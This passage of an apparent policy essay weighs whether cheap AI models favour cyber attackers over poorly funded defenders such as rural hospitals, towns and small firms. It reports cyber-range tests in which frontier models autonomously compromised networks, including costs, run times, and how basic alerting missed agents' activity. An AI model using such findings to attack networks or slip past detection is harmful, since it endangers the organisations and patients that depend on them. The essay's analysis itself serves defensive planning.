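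More computing still raises an attacker's chance of success, but a small amount provides most of the benefit. Crosley calculates that a model with a 30% chance per attempt will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 97% of the time, provided the attempts are independent and the target does not change. Ten attempts would cost a little over $4,000 at the estimated price of Mythos Preview. A gang with $4,000 would thus be far more likely to succeed than one with $400, but a state with $1 million to spend on the same network could gain at most another three percentage points.

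A gang could afford even very long runs. At the average Opus price of $0.85 per million tokens, the 5-billion-token attempt in the earlier example would cost $4,250, though the gang might not expect a clinic's ransom to cover that.

Large budgets could still matter in attacks on many organisations at once, or in the search for flaws in very secure software. If a thousand times more computing would solve some of Irregular's Elite challenges, states would have a clear advantage there. But rural hospitals and towns seldom rely on software that secure for protection. They are more likely to have old systems with publicly known flaws.

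Breunig's wider argument, that defenders must spend more tokens finding flaws than attackers do, does not depend on the price he gives, because cheaper tokens reduce both sides' costs. But cheaper tokens do weaken the case that only a state could pay for an attack of this kind.

An attacker also gains little by spending more on a model that is too weak. $85 would pay for 71 runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro, but the model got less far than Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones. It does save money on tasks it can handle. On those that both it and Opus 4.5 solved every time, it cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus. For harder tasks an attacker needs a better model, and developers restrict access to some of their best ones.

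### Alarms and live defenders

All of these tests are easier than a real attack in important ways. In The Last Ones, the agent starts inside the network, so it doesn't have to break in. Nobody is defending the network, and the agent isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI also designed the test to have a route to the end. CAISI concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once someone had given it access.

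Zero Energy had no live defenders either. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that the network was smaller than a typical company's and had no cloud systems or real users. A misconfigured router also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended.

Live defenders could reduce the value of extra computing. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of being caught in each hour it runs. It would have a 45% chance of lasting the 15.4 hours that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed on Zero Energy, but only an 11% chance of lasting GPT-6 Astra's 42.6 hours. Longer runs would be riskier as well as more expensive, and repeated attempts would give the defender more warnings. The 5% is invented, and a careful agent might be harder to detect, but in these conditions a faster model would help an attacker more than a larger budget.

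In a test closer to a real network, AISI staff spent two weeks in the summer of 2026 using several frontier models to look for weaknesses in a staging copy of the institute's own research platform, which had the same detection systems as the live version. One model found a five-step attack route for less than £150 in tokens. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event, but a more advanced monitor flagged some of the aggressive behaviour as abnormal, according to Crosley.

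Because the ranges lack defenders, they are a poor guide to an attack on a major bank, but a better one to an attack on a small firm or town that has only basic alerts and nobody on duty to answer them.

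## Attacking one target and defending all of them

The second premise is that an attacker can spend all of its computing on a chosen target, while a defender must cover everything it owns. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) illustrates this problem with the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built along part of its eastern border before the Second World War. The line left the Belgian border open, apparently in part because of the cost, and Germany planned its invasion to exploit the gap. Because an attacker can concentrate on any gap, a wall along a whole border is worth much more than twice as much as a wall along half of it.

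The premise therefore depends on whether a defender of software can close nearly all the gaps, and at what price.

### A contest to find flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the idea to zero-days, flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a system has N flaws. The attacker makes enough effort to find A of them and the defender enough to find D, and both search at random. The attacker can then expect to hold this many zero-days:

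zero-days = A × (N − D) ÷ N

The fraction (N − D) ÷ N is the share of flaws that the defender has missed. Neither side can find more than N flaws, so effort beyond that point adds nothing. With ten flaws, the formula gives these results:

| Flaws the defender finds | Zero-days if the attacker makes equal effort | Zero-days if the attacker makes double the effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
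| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

If the defender finds few of the ten flaws, an attacker who doubles its effort also doubles the number of zero-days it gets. If the defender finds nine, doubling the effort gains the attacker only a tenth of a zero-day on average. Even a hundred times the defender's effort would gain it no more, because only one usable flaw is left.

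"The defender" here means everyone with an interest in fixing the flaws, including the software's maker, its larger customers and outside researchers.

The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that effort yields discoveries at a steady rate and that nobody adds new flaws during the contest. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the pattern still holds when they relax the first two assumptions. If the two sides tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better. For example, if each side independently finds five of ten flaws, the attacker is left with 2.5 zero-days on average, but if both run the same AI model and it finds the same five, the attacker has none. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested in 2019 that automated tools might find the same flaws more often than human experts do.

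The result also holds only if there are few enough flaws for a defender to find most of them. In *After Cheap Discovery*, Sistany (2026) recalls the security researcher Eric Rescorla's 2004 objection that if flaws are very common, fixing one hardly changes how many remain. If a system has 10,000 flaws and each side finds 100, the attacker can expect to have 99 zero-days, because the defender will have found only about one of the same flaws.

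Real software also keeps changing. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models flaws that defenders discover and patch while a growing number of attackers target each one. The expected number of exploits stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both discovery and patching. Many organisations patch slowly, so better discovery alone would not be enough to protect them.

Finally, *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* objects that many organisations do not respond to a growing threat. If a program has ten flaws and AI lets an attacker find all of them instead of one, while the defender still finds only one, the expected number of zero-days rises from 0.9 to 9. The objection is weaker for software whose maker responds on its customers' behalf.

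### Breunig's spending race

Breunig claimed more bluntly that defenders must spend more tokens finding flaws than attackers do. He compared this to "proof of work", in which some cryptocurrencies make computers compete to solve a puzzle by trial and error, and those with more computing power win more often. He expected that programmers, after writing and reviewing their code, would add a "hardening" phase in which agents looked for exploits until the money ran out.

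Garfinkel and Dafoe's model does not support this rule. If the defender spends more and finds six of ten flaws while the attacker finds four, the attacker can still expect 1.6 zero-days. If the defender finds all ten, the attacker gets none, however much it spends. When flaws are very common, outspending the attacker hardly helps the defender. If there are 10,000 flaws and the defender finds 200, an attacker who finds 100 can still expect 98 zero-days.

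Breunig's rule would hold if both sides found flaws in the same order, from easiest to hardest, because the attacker would then have a zero-day only if it had searched further than the defender. The order could plausibly be the same when both sides can use the same models. But Breunig relied on AISI's test of Mythos Preview, which did not measure how many tokens a defender would have needed to find and fix the network's weaknesses.

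A defender might also make searching unprofitable without outspending anyone. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) describes an attacker who weighs the value of finding a flaw first against the cost of the search. If the attacker chooses its effort sensibly, the chance of a compromise is:

1 − √(discovery rate × repair rate ÷ threshold)

If the product of the defender's two rates reaches a threshold, the attacker does best to spend nothing. The threshold rises with the target's value and the productivity of the attacker's search, and falls as searching becomes more expensive.

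In this model, states have an advantage that has little to do with the size of their budgets. Suppose a clinic finds and repairs flaws just fast enough to deter a criminal gang. A state that values access to the clinic four times as highly has a threshold four times as high, and so a 50% chance of success against the same defence. Cheaper AI raises the threshold for both attackers. Improving a weak defence can at first increase the attacker's effort, because the attacker must work harder to stay ahead. By the formula, if repair speed stays the same, that effort peaks when the defence is a quarter of the way to the threshold.

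### Antirez's objection

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and blogs as antirez, replied to the comparison in *AI cybersecurity is not proof of work*. Enough guesses will eventually solve a proof-of-work puzzle, but a model that keeps searching the same code may never find the flaw, because its runs start to repeat the same reasoning. After that, the limit is the model's intelligence. He concluded that better models, and faster access to them, would win.

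His example was a 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview had found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful security review. To find it, a model has to work out that the code fails to check the start of a range, that a number can overflow, and that the two together can send the program down a path that should be impossible. The weaker models antirez tried sometimes reported the missing check or the overflow but did not work out how the two combined. Somewhat stronger models were less likely to report anything, because they made fewer false claims but still could not find the real problem.

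Niels Provos, who wrote the faulty code in 1998, ran his own test. *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model* describes his workflow, in which one agent directs several others, each of which continues the work from a shared written record. With this workflow, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a less capable model than Mythos Preview, identified the flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 then built a working demonstration with some human guidance. Provos had pointed the models at code he knew to be faulty, which made the task much easier than searching a whole operating system. But the workflow also uncovered previously unknown flaws in other widely used software, including an 18-year-old one that the open-weight model GLM 5.1 found.

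These results put antirez's threshold lower than he thought, but a threshold remains. Provos tried a smaller model that could not run the workflow at all, and he agrees that a model's quality limits what a good workflow can get out of it. Anthropic found a similar threshold for building exploits. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, Mythos Preview took full control of a program in 6% of trials on 100 difficult tasks and the open-weight GLM-5.3 did so in 4%, while Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never succeeded.

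Breunig is right that a longer search can find more of the flaws a model is able to recognise, but Antirez is right that more spending cannot expand that set indefinitely. If a defender's model can recognise only 60 of a system's 100 flaws, a larger budget will not reveal the other 40, and an attacker with a better model can look for them without competition from the defender. If both sides have the same model, the defender can hope to find every flaw that the model can recognise.

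### Whether flaws run out

Mozilla has searched its Firefox browser for security flaws with two generations of models. Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 flaws in one release. An early version of Mythos Preview later led to fixes for 271 in another, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. If all 271 were already there during the earlier search, Opus 4.6 had found at most 7.5% of the flaws the two models found in total. The later search may also have covered more code or used more computing power, so the difference may not be due to the model alone.

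Mozilla nevertheless concluded that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all. Mythos Preview had missed no kind of flaw that human experts can find, and an elite human could have found every flaw it did. If future models also find only flaws that humans can understand, defenders may eventually find every one. In the past, an attacker could spend months of expert labour on a single flaw that automated tools had missed, an advantage that cheap AI searches would take away.

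The second half of the argument is weaker than the first. Finding 271 flaws shows that a defender can find many, but not how many remain. If Mozilla had searched again with a stronger model and found very few, that would have been better evidence. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) disputes that the supply of flaws is finite even in principle. Mozilla also warns that AI-written code may become too complex for people to understand, in which case new flaws could appear as fast as models find them.

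Firefox is also an unusually favourable case because its skilled security team dropped other work to fix the flaws the models found. A town's billing system may have fewer flaws but nobody to look for them.

### The bill for a thousand components

Suppose an organisation runs 1,000 components, such as programs, software libraries and network devices, and searching each one for flaws costs $85. That is the price of AISI's long run with Opus, and it is within the $30 to $150 that Provos reports for a codebase. The organisation would pay $85,000 to search everything, while an attacker who picks ten components would pay $850.

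Suppose that 900 of the components are shared products whose makers search them once for everyone. The organisation then spends $8,500 to search only its own 100. This reduces the attacker's advantage from 100 to 1 to 10 to 1. The makers spend $76,500 on the other 900, or $76.50 per customer if they have 1,000 customers.

Breunig and Willison expect this effect to make open-source libraries more valuable, because all users benefit from the tokens anyone spends on securing them. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, is an example. In January 2026 its developers released fixes for 12 new flaws. The security company AISLE had found all 12 with its AI system, as it reported in *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* (2026).

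Attackers can also spread their costs, because they can use one flaw against many targets, as Schneier points out in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*. If an attacker spends $850 searching shared components and uses what it finds against 1,000 organisations, it has spent 85 cents on each. Breunig adds that attackers will spend more on searching popular software because it is worth more to them. Defenders have an advantage because a fix, once installed, stops every attacker from using that flaw, while attackers who keep their discoveries secret each have to pay for their own search.

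Somebody also has to check what the models report. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, found that a model asked to find bugs will report some whether or not the code has any. Suppose each search produces ten doubtful reports, and an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends 15 minutes on each. Checking then costs $250 per component, about three times the price of the search, and raises the bill for the organisation's own 100 components from $8,500 to $33,500. An attacker also has to check reports, but can stop at the first flaw that works. Provos reduces the work by requiring the model to demonstrate each flaw in running code.

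For shared software, much of this work falls on open-source maintainers, some of them volunteers. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that AI can rapidly increase the number of reports, but that maintainers' capacity to check them and release fixes does not automatically grow. The 900 shared components are therefore safe to leave to their makers only if those makers have enough people and money to do this work.

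### Searching again

A search goes out of date when the component changes or a better model appears. Suppose each component changes four times a year, and developers release four models a year worth using. If the organisation searches again each time, it pays for eight searches a year of every component that nobody else searches.

| Components the organisation searches itself | One search of each | Eight searches of each |
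| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | $85,000 | $680,000 |
| 100 | $8,500 | $68,000 |
| 10 | $850 | $6,800 |

The average small Canadian firm's entire security budget, about US$11,000 a year, would pay to search 16 components eight times, leaving nothing for checking the results or for any other protection. Searching only the changed parts would cost less, and prices may fall. But the attacker can wait for a new model and search ten components once, for $850, before the defender has searched them again.

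If the organisation has only ten components of its own, it can search everything that nobody else covers for the same price as the attacker's search, which removes most of the disadvantage the premise describes. A firm that rents standard software and lets the supplier run it may be close to this position, but a hospital with decades of locally built connections between its systems probably isn't.

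### An organisation's own software

The makers' searches also protect an organisation less if the attacker knows which components those searches don't cover. Suppose one component in twenty, spread evenly, has a flaw that would let an intruder in. An attacker who searches ten of the organisation's 1,000 components at random has a 40% chance of finding at least one such flaw. If the makers find and fix every flaw in the 900 shared components, that chance falls to 5%. But if the attacker picks all ten from the organisation's own 100 components, it rises to 42%.

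Sistany summarises an argument by the computer scientist Adam Chlipala that, until recently, most software was safe mainly because experts had better uses for their time. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* likewise notes that many parts of unglamorous programs have never been through a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program odd inputs until something breaks. An $85 search that replaces weeks of an expert's work removes that protection. This makes the premise more worrying for a small organisation than for a browser maker, whose software attackers were already studying closely.

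However, an attacker usually cannot get a copy of software that an organisation wrote for itself. Schneier expects this to make custom software harder for outsiders to exploit, unless its owner puts the code in a shared library. He also expects AI to produce much more custom software. That would mean more code that only its owner can check, but fewer flaws that an attacker could reuse against other organisations.

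Even an organisation that writes no code has its own accounts, passwords and settings, which no software maker can check for all its customers at once. Finding mistakes in them need not take many tokens. When AISI searched a test copy of its own research platform, every model it tried found something worth fixing, and the whole project used less than £1,000 in tokens, according to Crosley. But AISI needed its most experienced engineers to decide which reports mattered, and a town or clinic would find it harder to provide such engineers than to provide £1,000.

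### When the attacker has to stay hidden

An attacker can download a shared program and search it for months on its own machines without the defender noticing. To look for flaws in a custom system that it cannot copy, it has to send requests to the live system, which the owner may notice. Concentrating on one such target therefore adds to the risk of being caught with every attempt, as long runs inside a network do.

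Lohn lists "attackers only need one success" as an advantage of offence and "attackers must penetrate all defenses" as an advantage of defence. Both can be true of the same intrusion, because one flaw may be enough to get in, but the intruder may then have to get past several controls without being caught.

Some controls work even when defenders aren't watching and haven't found the flaw. In *The day after the zero-days*, Provos (2026) recommends hardware login keys, blocking outgoing connections by default and letting computers run only approved programs. These three controls would have impeded about 65% of the publicly reported breaches he analyzed. A server that cannot connect to the attacker's machines is harder to exploit whichever of its components has the flaw, so the defender does not have to find every flaw before the attacker does. Google began using hardware keys around 2010 and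 has since reported no successful password phishing against its employees. Provos writes that most companies still rely on passwords because switching would disrupt older systems built around them.

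## What hospitals and local governments spend on security

The third premise is that ordinary defenders cannot pay for the computing they would need. Whether a hospital or town can pay depends on its security budget and what else that budget has to cover. These figures are hard to find, partly because many of the people in charge of security don't know them.

### Hospital budgets

HIMSS (2025), a health-technology association, asked 273 people who run or oversee security at healthcare organisations what share of the IT budget went to security. The last column of the table applies each answer to a hypothetical hospital that spends $1 million a year on IT.

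| Share of IT budget spent on security | Respondents | Spending from a $1 million IT budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1% | $0 |
| 1–2% | 7% | $10,000–$20,000 |
| 3–6% | 19% | $30,000–$60,000 |
| 7–10% | 14% | $70,000–$100,000 |
| 11–14% | 7% | $110,000–$140,000 |
| More than 14% | 9% | More than $140,000 |
| No fixed share | 20% | Varies |
| Don't know | 23% | Unknown |

The most common answer was "don't know", up from 19% in 2023. Among respondents who named a share, the median answer falls just inside the 7–10% band. That probably overstates what a small hospital spends, because only half the respondents work for hospitals and other care providers. The rest include vendors, consultants and government staff. HIMSS reports that healthcare organisations have traditionally spent 6% or less.

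At 3–6%, the example hospital has $30,000 to $60,000 a year for security, enough to buy a useful amount of computing. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run against AISI's better-secured network cost $168. Ten runs at that price against the hospital's own network would cost $1,680, or about 3% to 6% of the security budget. That budget also has to pay for antivirus software, firewalls, backups, training and any security staff. The hospital would also need someone to fix whatever the model found.

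HIMSS ran its survey in November and December 2024, before models could complete attacks like these. Of the respondents, 52% expected their IT budgets to grow in the following year. Among those whose organisations set a specific security budget, 55% expected that budget to grow.

### Microsoft's estimate for rural hospitals

*The rural hospital cybersecurity landscape*, a 2025 Microsoft white paper by Burchfield, Clark and Kreofsky, includes an estimate of the cost of basic protection from Microsoft's security partners. They estimated that an independent rural hospital with about 50 beds and 200 computer users would need $30,000 to $40,000. That is somewhere between 6 and 16 months of the example hospital's security budget.

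The money would pay to fix the most serious weaknesses the partners found when they assessed more than 250 rural hospitals. The fixes include multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and a single system for managing accounts. Hospitals would also separate administrators' accounts from the ones staff use every day, which only 29% of the assessed hospitals did adequately. Only 43% received a passing grade for scanning for known flaws and installing patches promptly.

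Like the controls that Provos recommends, these measures can hinder an AI agent even if nobody has searched the hospital's software for unknown flaws.

Microsoft puts the cost at $40–45 million for about 1,000 independent rural hospitals and $70–75 million for all 2,100 rural hospitals in the United States. These totals do not quite match the price of $30,000–40,000 per hospital, which would give $30–40 million and $63–84 million. Even $84 million is about a tenth of what ransomware gangs collect in a year.

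The estimate covers a single round of repairs, which Burchfield and colleagues call a stop-gap. Their listed fixes do not include replacing old machines or paying someone to watch the network afterwards. Subscriptions would also need renewing.

Microsoft has a commercial interest in a low estimate, because it makes a hospital's first purchase easier to approve. The company sells software for managing accounts and checking identities, and its programme for rural hospitals offers some of them discounts of up to 75%. Hospitals that already use its office software can have a more advanced security package free for a year, after which they must pay or give it up. But the recommended fixes are standard advice, so there is more reason to doubt the estimated price than the fixes.

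For a hospital that can afford them, the repairs look like a good investment. Sky Lakes Medical Center, a 90-bed hospital in Oregon, suffered a ransomware attack in 2020 that disrupted its work for 28 days. It refused to pay the ransom, rebuilt or replaced 2,500 computers and spent $10 million. Sky Lakes is larger than the hospital in Microsoft's estimate, so suppose an attack on the smaller hospital would cost $1 million. The $40,000 repairs would then pay for themselves if they reduced the chance of such an attack by four percentage points over their lifetime.

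Many rural hospitals cannot easily make that investment. Burchfield and colleagues cite a 2024 study by the Chartis Group, a healthcare consultancy, which found that half of rural hospitals were losing money. In Kansas, the median hospital's costs exceeded its income by 10%. They also cite a survey which found that rural health leaders treated security as a "simmering" problem to be dealt with after more urgent ones.

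### State and local budgets

Public accounts rarely show what a government spends on security, because the money is usually part of a larger IT or agency budget. The *2026 NASCIO-Deloitte Cybersecurity Study* reports this problem even for state governments. NASCIO is the association of state chief information officers, and Deloitte is a consultancy that sells security services to states. They surveyed the chief security officers of all 50 states, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands, starting in October 2025.

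Only 22% of these officers were extremely or very confident that their state's own data and systems were protected, down from 48% in 2022. They were more worried about state information held by local governments and public universities, and 63% had little or no confidence that it was protected, up from 35%. Asked separately about local governments' security practices, none was very confident, 45% were somewhat confident and 43% were not very confident.

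These are opinions, and the officers have a reason to stress the danger when asking for money. But their budgets have also become tighter. The share reporting an increase of at least 6% fell from 40% in 2024 to 22% in the latest survey, while the share reporting a cut rose from zero to 16%.

Tennessee's chief information officer told a congressional subcommittee in May that many local governments in the state had no dedicated IT staff (Darby, 2026). Some relied on part-time or shared staff to run systems that support emergency services.

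Florida buys security tools for its local governments. Warren Sponholtz, the state's chief information officer, told the same hearing as Darby that Florida had put $30 million, $40 million and $15 million into the programme over the last three funding cycles. The state helps to protect nearly 500 counties and municipalities. Split evenly, the previous cycle's funding would have been about $80,000 each and the latest about $30,000, which is the low end of Microsoft's price for a single rural hospital. A town cannot rely on support that changes this much to pay for a long monitoring contract. StateScoop's *States confront growing cyber gaps as critical infrastructure threats rise, report finds* (2026) lists unreliable funding and the lack of resources in smaller jurisdictions among the main concerns of technology chiefs in other states.

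The federal government has helped through the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, which Congress created in 2021. States must spend at least 80% of the money on services for local governments. In June 2026, associations of state and local governments asked the Senate for $300 million a year, in line with past funding, according to SC Media's *State and local governments request $300 million for cybersecurity grants* (2026).

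### How MS-ISAC lost its federal funding

For more than 20 years, American state and local governments could also join a shared security service for free. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit, runs the service, which is called the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or MS-ISAC. When one member reports a new kind of attack, MS-ISAC warns the others. In *Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) loses federal funding*, Dowdall, Mellerio and colleagues list its other services, which included protection for individual computers, monitoring of members' internet addresses, analysis of suspicious files and help during an attack. Rural counties depended on these services because they had little other security.

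The service was cheap for each member because thousands of governments shared it. In March 2025 the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) cut $10 million from its budget. *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026), from the National Association of Counties (NACo), describes this as about half the budget, but CBN's *defunding local cyber defense network sparks national security warnings* puts the remaining money at about $27 million. These figures imply an original budget of $20 million to $37 million, or about $1,100 to $2,000 for each of the 18,574 members, which is far less than one month of a security specialist's time would cost.

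The remaining federal funding ended on 30 September 2025. CIS spent about $1 million a month of its own money to keep the service going and started charging for membership. An organisation with an annual budget below $25 million pays at most $1,495 a year, and one with a budget above $1 billion pays $29,995, according to CIS's *Upholding U.S. SLTT Resilience with Affordable Services*. A town with a $5 million budget would pay at most 0.03% of it for membership.

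Eight months later, MS-ISAC had 5,618 members, down 70%, the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported. They included 21 states, two territories and about 2,700 local bodies that had joined individually. Another 2,895 belonged through memberships that 15 states had bought for all their local governments. CIS's *A Milestone Moment for the MS-ISAC Community* celebrates passing 5,000 members as evidence of growth, but this is growth only when measured from the start of the fees.

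The loss of protection was probably smaller than the loss of members. MS-ISAC still received data from about 400,000 protected devices and nearly 1,100 network sensors, only slightly fewer than before, though these counts would barely reflect the loss of towns that only read the warnings. When CIS began removing organisations that had neither paid nor cancelled, it started with those that used few of its services. In the NASCIO and Deloitte survey, the share of states that turn to MS-ISAC when responding to an incident also fell, from 57% in 2024 to 24% in 2026.

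### The argument over the cut

CISA said its agreement with CIS reached its "planned end" in September 2025. It said the change would strengthen accountability and let local governments defend themselves, with help from federal grants, free tools and CISA's experts. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent agency, also argued that MS-ISAC duplicated services available elsewhere.

John Gilligan, the head of CIS, called that "clearly a mistake". He argued that local governments would not spend their own scarce money on a service they could get elsewhere for free. Cybersecurity Dive also reported that MS-ISAC supplied more than 90% of the information CISA distributed about threats to state and local governments. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, called the cut an "own-goal" for an administration that puts homeland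 defence first.

Gilligan's argument shows that some governments found the service worth buying, but most of the old members had not bought it. They had different reasons for leaving, so the departures do not settle whether the service was redundant. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and its departure cut off nearly 500 local bodies. Kentucky reviewed its own security programmes and decided that membership was not good value. Others had already passed their budgets for the year when the fees arrived.

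The government's alternatives were weaker than CISA suggested. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which handles the grants, at first barred states and towns from spending them on MS-ISAC services. In July 2026 it allowed them to buy individual services but not memberships that bundle several, because it could not judge whether a bundle's price was reasonable, according to SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026). CIS has since announced that grants can pay for membership. CISA also had fewer staff to help, having lost about a third of them in a year, according to New York's testimony at the hearing where Darby spoke.

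Senator Mark Warner has proposed a bill to restore MS-ISAC's federal funding (GovTech, *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC*, 2026). CIS has started a trial of AI defence tools with OpenAI. By November 2026, 16 states had bought memberships for all their local governments.

### Statewide services in Tennessee and New York

Tennessee chose to protect its towns and counties, though it has no legal duty to, because an intruder in one local network can endanger the rest of the state. The state's technology office has received about $21 million in federal grants over four funding cycles. It spent nearly all of this on local governments and kept 5% for administration.

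The state looked for services that required little work from the towns. It paid for software that monitors each computer for suspicious activity, for specialists to deal with the alerts, and for outside firms to manage security in places without IT staff. The programme has protected 89,684 computers and other devices and trained 21,236 local employees. Even if the whole $21 million had been spent on the devices, it would have come to only $234 per device over the four cycles.

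Darby reports that security improved by 19.2% among the organisations that took part consistently for three years. The figure comes from a questionnaire in which 208 organisations scored themselves from 1 to 7. Their average score for detecting attacks rose from 2.98 in 2023 to 4.05 in 2025. A score of 4 means that an organisation has partly documented its procedures, and 5 means that it is putting them into practice or has formally accepted the risk, so the average participant still had much to do. The questions also changed in 2025, and organisations that complete a security review three years running are probably more diligent than most.

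The evidence from New York is better because the state counted attacks. It provides similar monitoring for 102,806 devices in county and local governments. Colin Ahern, its director of security and intelligence, testified that ransomware incidents reported to the state fell from 14 in 2023, when the service began, to none in the first four months of 2026. If incidents occurred independently at the 2023 rate, the chance of none in four months would be less than 1%, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck. The monitoring may not be the only cause, however, because New York also expanded its security operations centre. Ahern gave no comparison with similar counties outside the programme.

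Ahern also compared two intrusions in 2024. In a county with the service, specialists detected and removed the intruder's software in 37 minutes. A similar intrusion in a county without it took two days to clear up. These are only two cases, but the difference would matter greatly against an AI agent that needs five hours to take over a network.

Tennessee's approach has an advantage over a service that mainly sends warnings, because a warning is of little use to a town with nobody to act on it. But the state bought local governments a year of MS-ISAC membership rather than replacing MS-ISAC with its own programme, according to the State of Tennessee's *Cyber Communication 2025* (2025). Nearly 300 organisations have joined the centre through the state's efforts.

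Tennessee also depends on federal money. Darby warned that without further grants, local governments would lose the monitoring, which requires a continuing subscription. Quinlan (2026), in *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO’s congressional priorities*, reported that in September 2026 NASCIO made restoring the grant programme its top request to Congress.

### Money, staff and old equipment

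NASCIO and Deloitte asked state security officers to name their five biggest barriers. Old equipment and software tied for first with the growing sophistication of attacks, each named by 65% of officers. A lack of money was named by 59%, up from 25% in 2022, and too few staff by 41%. These percentages don't show which barrier holds states back most. The barriers are connected, since states with more money could replace equipment and hire people.

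Price does not seem to have been the only obstacle to small governments joining MS-ISAC. Governments with budgets below $25 million could ask for a free first year, according to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026). Yet in mid-2026, only 254 of the 1,592 members with budgets that small were receiving free or discounted membership, and thousands of local bodies had neither signed up nor cancelled. Texas bought a membership that more than 6,000 public bodies could use for free through November 2026, according to GovTech. Statewide memberships had brought in only 2,895 local members in total by mid-2026, so if Texas's was among them, fewer than half of the eligible Texan bodies had joined.

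Some organisations may have decided the service was not worth having, or never heard of it. But free services still take time to set up and use, and so do grants. One state officer told NASCIO and Deloitte that it was hard to get eligible organisations to apply for federal money, and another blamed the complicated application process.

Hospitals are also short of time. At Greenwood Leflore in Mississippi, the director of information systems told Microsoft that the small IT department would have needed at least 18-24 months just to start on its most serious risks. At Lakewood, a hospital in Minnesota, outside help cut the time needed to install security tools from 6-8 months to 10-12 weeks. Both examples come from Microsoft's account of its own programme, but they fit what Darby found in Tennessee's towns.

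Security teams are increasingly short of staff because they lack the money to pay them. The share of state officers who listed a lack of available security professionals among their main barriers fell from 50% in 2022 to 22% in 2026. *Some hospitals are spending more on cybersecurity, but not always on staff* (Southwick, 2025) reports that Lee Kim of HIMSS said she knew many people with healthcare security experience who were looking for work. Among organisations that expected larger security budgets, 57% told HIMSS that the increase would significantly improve their tools, but only 31% said the same of staffing. Recruiting may still be harder in rural areas, where hospitals struggle to attract specialists of any kind.

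A small hospital cannot afford round-the-clock security cover on its own. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time employees, even before holidays and sick leave. At an assumed $100,000 each, they would cost at least $420,000 a year, which is 7 to 14 times the example hospital's security budget. If one team could watch 100 hospitals, each would pay $4,200 a year. The team might need more than one person on duty, but sharing would still make cover affordable for hospitals that could not hire their own staff.

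The third premise is therefore right that hospitals and towns are short of money, but computing is a small part of the shortfall. The example hospital could pay for ten AI attacks on its own network, but fixing the weaknesses they revealed might occupy its IT staff for months, so cheaper tokens would help little.

AI could worsen the staff shortage. Darby expects monthly patching to become too slow as models find and exploit flaws more quickly, and expects government security teams to do more emergency work on flaws that software makers have not yet patched. But AI can also do some of the security teams' work. Of the 51 state officers who answered, 23 told NASCIO and Deloitte that they already used generative AI in their security operations, and another 21 planned to within a year. One uses it to sort alerts, which would otherwise take up an analyst's time.

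Automating the response is harder. Another officer said that state analysts often need a local government's permission before acting on its network, and that waiting for it had become too dangerous. If towns let software isolate a suspicious computer without asking first, a small team could protect many more of them. But a mistake could shut down a working emergency line, so even a town that gets the software free has to decide how far to trust it.

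Old equipment limits what people or AI can do to protect a hospital. If a manufacturer no longer issues patches, finding another flaw in its product doesn't give the hospital a fix to install. Microsoft's programme offers rural hospitals one free year of extra security updates for Windows 10, which Microsoft no longer supports. After that, a hospital has to pay for further updates, replace the computers or isolate them from the rest of the network. Replacing a computer is expensive, but so is keeping it updated or isolated when a medical device works only with that computer.

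## Why small firms spend little, and whether that still makes sense

Many hospitals and towns want more security than they can afford. Small firms often have some money to spare but spend it on other things, which may have been sensible until recently. If attackers seldom bothered with firms of their size, thorough protection would have cost more than the losses it prevented. For small firms, the third premise therefore depends on both what they can afford and how much security they need now that AI has made attacks cheaper.

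### Spending and basic precautions

Average security spending by small Canadian firms nearly doubled between 2019 and 2021, from C$10,000 to C$19,000, according to Statistics Canada. The apparent fall to C$15,000 in 2023 may not be real, because that average comes from dividing rounded totals.

Firms with fewer than ten employees, which the Canadian survey leaves out, probably spend much less. In a 2019 survey of Australian businesses with up to 199 employees, including sole traders, 48% spent less than A$500 a year on security and only 2% spent A$50,000 or more, according to Statista's *Annual cyber security expenditure by small to medium businesses in Australia*.

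The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from Britain's technology department, DSIT, covered 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025, including very small firms but not sole traders.

| Share of UK businesses | Micro (1–9 employees) | Small (10–49) | Medium (50–249) | Large (250 or more) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use an outside security provider | 44% | 64% | 70% | 42% |
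| Trained staff in the past year | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% |
| Have a formal security policy | 31% | 52% | 75% | 89% |
| Noticed a breach or attack in the past year | 42% | 46% | 65% | 69% |
| Suffered a cyber crime in the past year | 17% | 24% | 41% | 48% |

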